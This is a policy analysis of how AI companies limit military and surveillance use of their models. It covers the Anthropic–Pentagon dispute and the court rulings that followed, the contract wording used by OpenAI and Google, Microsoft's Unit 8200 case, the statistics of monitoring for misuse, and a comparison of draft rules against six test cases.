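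Random audits also suit companies with many customers. Suppose 400 business customers declare that their projects have none of the listed outcomes, and four of them are lying. If the company audits 100 at random and always recognises a false declaration, it has about a 68% chance of catching at least one liar. If it repeats the audit every year, a customer who lies each time has a 58% chance of being caught within three years. The audit has to include the customer's own records, because the prompts alone may be consistent with a false declaration.

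Copying the committees would be riskier because an integrator's staff may all depend on the same sale, whereas a university biologist can often judge a colleague's experiment without gaining anything from it. The integrator could still make the first assessment, because it knows the product, but the AI company should choose who checks that assessment and pay that person whether or not the project goes ahead.

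## Writing the limits into government contracts

Most customers accept an AI company's use policy as written, but a government can negotiate its own version. As Anthropic dealt with the American military, its limits moved from one end of the targeting sequence to the other. In 2024 the company let selected agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis but still banned its use with weapons. By February 2026 it objected to only two uses, neither of which was proposing targets. The Pentagon would not accept those two limits and excluded Claude from its supply chain.

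### How Anthropic's exceptions grew

Anthropic announced its first exceptions for governments in June 2024. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed it. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design and use, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations.

These exceptions closely followed the distinction between analysis and action. An agency could use Claude to summarise intercepted letters about a depot, but not to help with an attack. Even then, it was debatable whether ranking the depot's trucks counted as analysis or action.

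The exceptions later became much broader. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for the Pentagon's work in January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Breaking into an enemy's network is an operational task on any definition, so Anthropic was no longer limiting this customer to analysis. Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare had applied throughout. Both were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

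### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 the American news outlet The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Officials had heavily redacted many of them.

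The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. All four contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The published passages list analytical and operational work together and set no stricter terms for either, though the redacted parts may.

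Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the military. She has a point, because a company that agrees to work on autonomous systems can hardly claim that it only supplies text summaries. But not all autonomous systems are weapons. Anthropic could help with an unmanned supply lorry, for example, without breaking either of its limits.

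The contracts also weaken the defence that a supplier can't know what its product is for. They let the companies receive briefings on military missions and threats, and datasets for testing models on the Pentagon's use cases. In return, the companies would advise on strategy and forecast the risks of their models. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objected that companies shouldn't assess the risks of their own products.

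The documents show less about oversight. An amended OpenAI contract of 27 February 2026 has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section. This doesn't prove that those companies have no oversight, since The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

### The demand for any lawful use

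In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services.

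The memo also directed the military to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026) thinks in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that these constraints could include refusals built into the model as well as restrictions written into the contract. If so, a company that accepted the clause but trained its model to decline certain targeting requests might still be violating it.

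Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. For the limit on surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for example, legally buy location records for millions of phones. A few analysts could use them to follow a few dozen people, whereas a model might reconstruct the daily movements of a whole city. Like Anthropic's public ban on tracking people through old data, this limit treats the analysis itself as the harm.

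The limit on weapons applies at the action end of the sequence. In its statement of 26 February, Anthropic defined fully autonomous weapons as those that remove humans from the process entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Claude could therefore propose a target, give its coordinates and recommend a missile, as long as a person approved the attack. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it did not think current models were reliable enough to select and engage targets without people.

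The day after that statement, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. If so, the Pentagon was giving up very little by accepting them, but they also gave Anthropic little protection in the cases that had caused the most public concern, such as the use of Claude in Maven to suggest targets in Iran.

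The Pentagon worried about emergencies. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, asked Amodei in December about hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

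If Michael's account is accurate, this was a poor arrangement for both sides. Officers would lose time they needed, and Anthropic would take on the operational role it said it didn't want. The company could have written an exception for missile defence in advance, but that would not have settled the whole dispute because Michael also rejected any line between defensive and offensive weapons, as The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports. He called the proposed limits "just not workable".

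### Two designations and two rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

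Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
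|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or other subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Sets this designation aside | Leaves this designation in place |

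In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, then largely abandoned the memo's central claim, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems. The company could not access, alter or shut down such a model. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

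The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a small news site, quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

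The two rulings can coexist legally, and the appeals court said it did not disagree with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They differ more directly on why the Pentagon acted. The order of events seems to support Judge Lin's explanation better, because the restrictions had been in place for two years before the public argument and nobody had called them a security risk. But the majority has a simpler explanation, which is that the ultimatum was about a contract term and Anthropic rejected it.

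The Washington ruling matters to other suppliers because they all shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how its product is used. On the majority's reading, an AI company can still ask for such limits, but it may lose far more than the contract by doing so.

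On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

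In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and in October Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had replaced Claude. A victory for Anthropic would not necessarily reverse this, since the company accepts that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The limits in Anthropic's competitors' contracts now matter most in practice.

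### OpenAI's and Google's wording

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and then defines its limits mostly by reference to existing rules.

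Under the clause on weapons, the military may not use the model to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also may not use the model to make other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a human to approve. If the rules don't require human control of a weapon, the clause doesn't either. Anthropic's proposed limit would have applied whether or not the rules required human control.

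OpenAI relies on more than this wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has engineers with security clearances working with the military. In its view, fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. That seems right for a drone that has to keep working after losing its radio link, but less obvious for a weapon that stays connected and could receive its instructions from a data centre.

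The company added a clause on surveillance on 2 March, after public criticism. It bars the intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought. This is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it isn't restricted to "mass" surveillance. However, Tillipman points out that "intentionally" leaves room for argument if information about particular Americans turns up as a by-product of a broader task. For example, an analyst who asks for unusual movements near a base and receives the names of twelve Americans may not have intended to monitor any of them.

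Google's agreement for classified networks is public only through press reports. The reported text mentions "target selection" in its language on autonomous weapons, which is closer to target nomination than the other two companies' wording. But the agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over the military's lawful decisions, so the Pentagon could proceed even if Google cited the phrase in a complaint.

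### What Directive 3000.09 covers

OpenAI's contract cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets for the operator.

Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so this standard is more flexible than people often assume. But senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

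A stand-alone program that ranks targets is not a weapon system, so the directive generally doesn't cover it. If the same software runs inside an armed drone and shows the operator the three most important vehicles, the drone is probably a semi-autonomous weapon system and the directive applies, even though the task is the same. Maven is harder to classify because its users can both rank targets and order strikes in it, but a person still selects the target.

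The passage in OpenAI's contract that cites the directive requires rigorous testing of AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". It omits the word "weapon", so OpenAI could argue that the testing requirement also covers decision support. The Pentagon would have the stronger argument, because the passage attributes the requirement to the directive, which is about weapons.

The directive is also only a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change without Congress's approval. In February 2026 OpenAI's contract still cited the version of 25 January 2023, and Yudilevich, a blogger for The Times of Israel, wrote around March that the Trump administration had not modified the policy. OpenAI says its contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot assess this without the full text. Anyone who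 cites the directive in a contract should at least give its date, as OpenAI did, and state that later changes don't apply.

### Ranking 200 possible targets

Suppose a staff officer gives a model a list of 200 possible targets and asks it to rank them by military importance. A human commander will read the ranking and decide which to attack.

| Terms | Relevant limit | May the model rank the targets? |
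|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exceptions of 2024 | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed, use of weapons banned | Probably not, though an agency could call it analysis |
| Anthropic's position in February 2026 | No fully autonomous weapons | Yes |
| OpenAI's agreement | No taking over decisions that require human approval | Yes, because the commander still decides |
| Google's agreement, as reported | "Target selection" under autonomous weapons | Probably, and Google has no veto |
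| Any lawful use, with no exceptions | Existing law | Yes, if the military's use is lawful |

Anthropic's public policy would probably ban this ranking as help with violence. A private company designing a targeting product therefore faces a stricter rule than an army at war. Treating a lawful government this way may be reasonable, but it makes the public policy a poor guide to what the model does in the most dangerous setting.

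OpenAI's extra safeguards make little difference here. A headquarters can still rank targets through the cloud. The company's safety software could block the request, and the principles OpenAI published in July 2026 call for more scrutiny of tools close to the use of force. But the contract allows all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the software blocked something lawful, and the published clauses don't make this clear.

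If the commander approved all 200 targets with one click, the results in the table would stay the same. Anthropic's limit requires only that humans remain involved, and OpenAI's requires human approval where other rules require it. Neither limit sets conditions for a real review, such as enough time or independent evidence.

The texts differ only if the software sends the first 50 targets to armed drones without asking anyone. Anthropic's limit would clearly ban this. OpenAI's clause would ban it if law or policy required human control of those drones, which might depend on what level of human judgment officials considered appropriate. Google's reported language covers it, but without a veto. The first case was already routine during the months the companies and the Pentagon spent arguing about this last one.

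### Elected governments or suppliers

The case for the government starts with accountability, because voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not Amodei. Michael argued that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say on how the military uses AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

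Private limits can also be hard to follow in practice, because an officer using an integrator's product may not know which company's model a given feature uses, and so which rules apply. Soldiers already have to follow public law, and a single law would be easier for them to follow than limits that vary by company.

Suppliers reply that they know things about their products that their customers don't. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess military operations. A crane manufacturer similarly states a maximum load without claiming the right to decide what anyone builds. Anthropic made a similar point in March, saying that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and not operational decisions.

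This argument works for autonomous weapons, but test results could weaken it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so they can gather their own evidence about reliability. If their tests showed that a model made fewer mistakes than human operators, Anthropic would need a better reason to keep the ban. A supplier that relies on its technical knowledge should say what test results would change its mind.

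The surveillance limit is more of a moral judgment. Amodei noted that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so "any lawful use" would permit it too. A company has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. But a company that refuses to sell something isn't deciding what the government may do, since the government can buy it elsewhere or build it. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

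The two sides were closer on this point than their public statements suggested. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Judge Lin agreed. If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, the government would have kept its right to decide on its operations, and the company its right to decide what it sells. But a military that has built its planning around one model can't replace it immediately, which gives the supplier real power for several months.

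Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, thinks both sides are using contracts for a job they weren't designed to do, which she calls regulation by contract. Unlike statutes, which apply to everyone and which lawmakers debate in public, these agreements bind only the parties, and the public sees only what the parties choose to release. OpenAI's chief executive announced changes to its surveillance terms on social media.

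Tillipman's criticism of enforcement is even more damaging for use policies. When a contract refers to what is lawful, the government is usually the first to interpret it, and often the only one at the time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees must generally keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with Anthropic was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract in which the parties negotiate even the procedure for disputes. A supplier may be able to terminate the contract, but by then the contested strike or search has happened. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

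She wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. A statute on target nomination would solve the problem of switching suppliers, since it would apply equally to Claude, Gemini and an open-weight model that the military runs itself. It would also give the limits the democratic authority that Anthropic lacks. But Congress could just as easily write "any lawful use" into law. Until it acts, contracts may be the only place where anyone has written down a limit beyond existing law, and even a weak limit is worth having. So far, some senators have sent letters, released in March by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), asking companies that had reportedly accepted the any-lawful-use standard which models they had provided and whether anyone had trained or tested these models for autonomous warfare without human oversight.

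The demand may also spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts. According to Tillipman, the draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or "conduct analyses" because of a supplier's own policies. A federal police agency could then ask for a ranking of twelve suspects, which Anthropic bans because it suggests whom to investigate, and object to a refusal on the grounds that the ranking is an analysis.

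## Finding out what happens to outputs after delivery

A limit in a contract has little effect if the supplier never learns that a customer has broken it. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, yet journalists reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. A few months earlier, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no breach.

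### One phone call and four readers

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a call between two cousins. One says he will bring the battery to a workshop on Thursday. He means a car battery, but in their language, as in English, the word can also mean a group of guns. The agency uses an integrator's program, which sends the recording to an AI company's model. The model translates and summarises the call, writing that the man is moving an artillery battery to the workshop. An analyst copies this into a file, and an officer reads it and adds the workshop to a target list.

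| Party | What it sees | What it usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The recording, the request and the summary | Who the cousins are and who will read the summary |
| Integrator | The agency's account and the number of calls it processes | What the agency does with the summaries |
| Analyst | The summary, the phone numbers and the workshop's address | The original wording, unless she opens the recording |
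| Officer | A file about a workshop that holds artillery | That the claim depends on one translated word |

The AI company has the recording and could find the mistake, but it doesn't know that anyone's life depends on the translation, and the officer who does know may never hear the call.

Much of this chain exists. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. The military says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations, but one officer had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations into Hebrew.

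OpenAI told the reporters that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That can be true even if the military used OpenAI's models every day, because the military was Microsoft's customer.

### What a request reveals

A request to translate a call and list the places it mentions could come from a defence lawyer, a journalist or an army. The army doesn't have to disguise its request, since it needs the same translation as the others, and it doesn't have to give a reason, because the model can translate accurately without one.

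A provider can often learn more from the pattern of use than from any single request. A defence lawyer might send twenty calls in a month, but very few organisations have millions to send. According to Mednick and colleagues, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An increase that large would justify asking the customer what had changed, though it doesn't prove misuse, since an army at war also has more ordinary documents to translate.

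AI agents can leave better evidence of how their outputs are used. Suppose the agency tells an agent to find out where the enemy keeps its artillery and update the records. The agent searches 10,000 transcripts, summarises 40 of them, looks up the workshop on a map and adds it to the target list. If the agent runs on the AI company's servers, one log may contain both the mistranslated word and the new entry, so the company can see what the summary was used for.

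This evidence may come too late, because the agent can go from the transcript to the target list in seconds. A monitor has to check the last step before the agent takes it. The agency can also give a neutral name, such as "update record", to the tool that changes the list, or have one agent write the summary and another program add the entry. Anthropic makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, but someone still has to notice a breach.

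### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 collects electronic intelligence for the Israeli army, like the National Security Agency in the United States. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that it had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

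The project began in late 2021, when the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sariel won support for a separate area within Azure, according to the sources. Until then the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. The new goal was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

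Three intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The article doesn't link any particular strike to a particular call, so the claim about targeting depends on these unnamed sources.

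Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. One intelligence source doubted that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware. The source said the unit had told them that its servers were full and that the files were audio, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

Microsoft's terms clearly applied, because the Israeli defence ministry had agreed to the same acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as other customers. These require human oversight and access controls, and forbid uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits. Microsoft also said its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

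Storing a recording is even further from action than analysing it, so a rule that classified uses by task would have restricted the archive very little. Microsoft probably couldn't have proved that any call had led to a strike, but it didn't have to, because its rule covered the archive based on the archive's purpose.

### What Microsoft's reviews could examine

Microsoft had carried out its first review after earlier press reports and employee complaints. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal team and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military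 for war*, noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business says in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review covered the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The reviewers never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to open theirs in this kind of investigation.

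On 25 September Smith announced that the review had still found evidence in these business records for parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the army's statement in August that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions belonging to a unit in the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that these uses had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity and language translation. The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so the suspension may mainly have changed which company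 stored the calls, rather than ending the surveillance.

Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft's own controls had not stopped the project in more than three years, but the company acted 50 days after the article appeared.

The general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary stepped down in May 2026. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) presented this as a move to a new career, but Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked it to an investigation of the subsidiary's work with the ministry. According to IHRB, Microsoft had also been alarmed that the servers were in Europe, which exposed it to EU law, so the use policy may not have been its only reason for acting.

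The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft declared the inquiry over in early June, with the September findings unchanged. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. So the public still does not know whether, or how often, the recordings helped to choose targets.

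### A case that OpenAI found itself

AI companies sometimes detect surveillance without help from the press. In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably operated from China, that had used its models to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool looked for calls to join protests about human rights in China and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that the authorities had received anything.

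OpenAI had two advantages over Microsoft. It could examine what the users had typed, and the users had explained what they were doing because they had to describe the product's purpose in a sales pitch. If they had asked only for translations of social media posts, OpenAI would have known much less about their purpose. The ban had a limited effect because the monitoring tool appeared to run on Meta's Llama model.

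### Why most alarms are false

If forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very good monitor flags will be innocent. Suppose an AI company receives one million requests, of which 1,000 contribute to a forbidden decision. Its monitor catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds a forbidden decision | 950 | 50 |
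| Does not | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 flagged requests, only 950, or 8.7%, are forbidden. If the company suspended an account for every flag, it would be wrong more than ten times for each time it was right, but it would catch none of the forbidden requests if it ignored the flags.

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few forbidden requests. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent requests instead of 1%, false alarms would fall from 9,990 to 999, and nearly half of the flags would be correct. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only 50 correct flags and leave the number of false alarms unchanged.

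The company can also count flags by customer. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 customers who send 1,000 each, and all the forbidden requests come from one of them. That customer gets about 950 flags, while the others get about ten each, so a reviewer could find the right account in minutes. But if every customer sends one forbidden request, each gets about 11 flags and the counts don't help the reviewer. False alarms can also cluster in one account. For example, a firm that translates wiretaps for defence lawyers might set off the monitor with nearly every request.

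The 95% figure is too high for the intercepted call. If the army and the defence lawyer send identical requests, a monitor that reads only the requests has to flag both or neither. A better model can't solve this, because the requests don't contain the information that separates the two cases.

### What a supplier can arrange in advance

Microsoft needed to know what the files contained. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped, because Microsoft already knew who Unit 8200 was. The company is now revising the reviews it does before national security contracts. In such a review, a supplier could ask what kind of data the customer will upload, how much, and which decisions the results will inform. If a customer who described a cybersecurity project then uploaded millions of hours of audio, the supplier would have a contradiction to investigate.

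The integrators' customers have to answer the same questions. An AI company could require each integrator to include the AI company's limits in its customer contracts, disclose which government agencies use the product, and report suspected breaches. If OpenAI didn't know that the Israeli military was using its models through Azure, it would have learned this from such a disclosure. However, an integrator may not want to report one of its best customers, so the AI company also needs a right to check.

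Keeping logs helps enforcement but reduces privacy. A company that kept and read every request would find more misuse, but hospitals and law firms would have good reason to leave. If the company read intercepted calls to protect the callers, even more strangers would see them. The second Microsoft review suggests a reasonable compromise of starting with bills, data volumes and the names of the services in use. These records can justify questions and even a suspension, although they can't show what an officer did with a summary.

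An audit can also work backwards from decisions to outputs. The auditor picks refused loans or target-list entries at random and looks in each file for material from the model. If 2% of the decisions involved a forbidden use, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. For this to work, the customer has to keep the model's outputs in its files and label them so that an auditor can recognise them. Banks are used to auditors, but an intelligence agency would have to give an auditor a security clearance and access to its files, which few suppliers could insist on.

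OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits, partly through classifiers it runs and updates itself. But Azure is also a cloud, and Microsoft still could not look at the files because of its privacy promises. A classifier might detect an instruction to steer a drone but be unable to identify which translated call will end up in a target file.

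OpenAI's cleared engineers, who work alongside the military, may well learn how a summary is used. But people who work closely with a customer may come to share its aims, and secrecy rules may forbid them from telling headquarters what they have seen. Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200, and some had once served in it. Microsoft is now re-examining how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A supplier that wants to rely on cleared staff should agree with the government beforehand on what those staff may report and to whom.

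Whistleblowers and leaked documents exposed the use of Azure when the other methods had failed. Microsoft has since added a section to its internal reporting portal where employees can anonymously raise concerns about how customers use its technology. The company says it does not allow retaliation. But the portal is for Microsoft's employees, and many of the journalists' sources were Israeli intelligence officers. A supplier could open a similar channel to the staff of its customers and integrators, and have someone outside sales read the reports.

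### The auditors due by 31 December

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Palantir are not among them. The promise is part of a 29 September accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

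These auditors may or may not examine how companies enforce their use policies. Monitoring "model safety" would normally mean testing how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users, rather than finding out what an army does with a translation. But Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord also covers internal controls. A company's system for catching forbidden uses is arguably one of these. The companies are due to set standards for their controls in January, and those standards could settle the question.

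An auditor with this task could take a random sample of flagged accounts and check how long the company took to investigate each one and what it did. The auditor could also estimate what share of forbidden requests the monitor catches by setting up test accounts that imitate forbidden uses, some obvious and some as bland as the request to translate the cousins' call. Checking a sample of ordinary requests would give the rate of false alarms. With both rates, an outsider could repeat the calculation above for a real product.

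## Drafting a better rule and testing it on fixed cases

Auditors can check whether an AI company enforces its use policy, but good enforcement won't help if the policy restricts the wrong things. A drafter has four main ways to decide which uses need strict terms:

- Rule A, the task rule, applies them to operational tasks and leaves analysis and prediction alone.
- Rule B, the named-output rule, keeps rule A's tiers but treats three outputs as operational: a proposed or ranked target, the location of a named person, and a risk score for a named person.
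- Rule C, the reliance rule, applies them when a serious decision relies heavily on an output. A serious decision is one that could cost someone their life, liberty, home or job, or their access to credit or medical care.
- Rule D, the end-use rule, applies them to military, intelligence, criminal justice and hiring uses. Customers must prove who they are and what they will use the model for before they get access.

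To compare the rules fairly, suppose the strict terms are the same under each one. Under these terms, the customer must describe its project in advance, a qualified person must check the outputs against evidence the model did not produce, and the supplier may refuse the project.

### Six cases

Each case has a harmful version, which a good rule would catch, and a harmless version, which it would leave alone.

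| Case | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting vehicles in drone video | An army attacks a convoy after the model mistakes two buses for troop carriers | A road authority retimes its traffic lights |
| Ranking a target list | A commander approves the top 50 without examining them | Students at a military college rank invented targets |
| Translating intercepted calls | An officer adds a workshop to a target list because of one mistranslated word | A defence lawyer decides which calls to hear in full |
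| Scoring the risk of reoffending | A judge sends someone to prison because of a high score | A researcher tests the scores on old, anonymous records |
| Summarising job applications | A recruiter rejects people after reading only the summaries | A recruiter who will interview everyone uses the summaries to prepare |
| Forecasting a flood for an evacuation order | An official calls off an evacuation because of the forecast alone | An official compares the forecast with river gauges and other forecasts |

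The next table shows, in order, whether each rule applies the strict terms to the harmful version, whether it leaves the harmless version alone, and whether the supplier can tell which terms apply. The supplier runs the model on its own servers, so it sees the requests, the answers and the account details, but not what happens afterwards.

| Case | A: task | B: named output | C: reliance | D: end use and end user |
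|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | No, yes, yes | No, yes, yes | Partly, yes, no | Yes, yes, partly |
| Target list | Partly, partly, partly | Yes, no, yes | Yes, yes, no | Yes, partly, yes |
| Intercepted calls | No, yes, yes | Partly, partly, yes | Partly, yes, no | Yes, yes, partly |
| Reoffending | No, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Partly, yes, no | Yes, partly, yes |
| Job applications | No, yes, yes | No, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no | Yes, no, partly |
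| Flood | No, yes, yes | No, yes, yes | Yes, yes, partly | No, yes, yes |

Rule A fully catches none of the harmful versions, rule B catches two, rule C three and rule D five. The comparison is a little unfair to rule A, because none of the six cases is plainly operational. Rule A would apply the strict terms if the model itself ordered the strike or rejected the applicant. Adding up the answers would also be misleading, because missing a bad target ranking is much worse than making a military college fill in a form.

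On a classified network, the supplier may not see any requests, in which case it could no longer apply rules A and B by itself. Rule D would be less affected, because the supplier knows when it signs the contract that the customer is an army.

### The disputed answers

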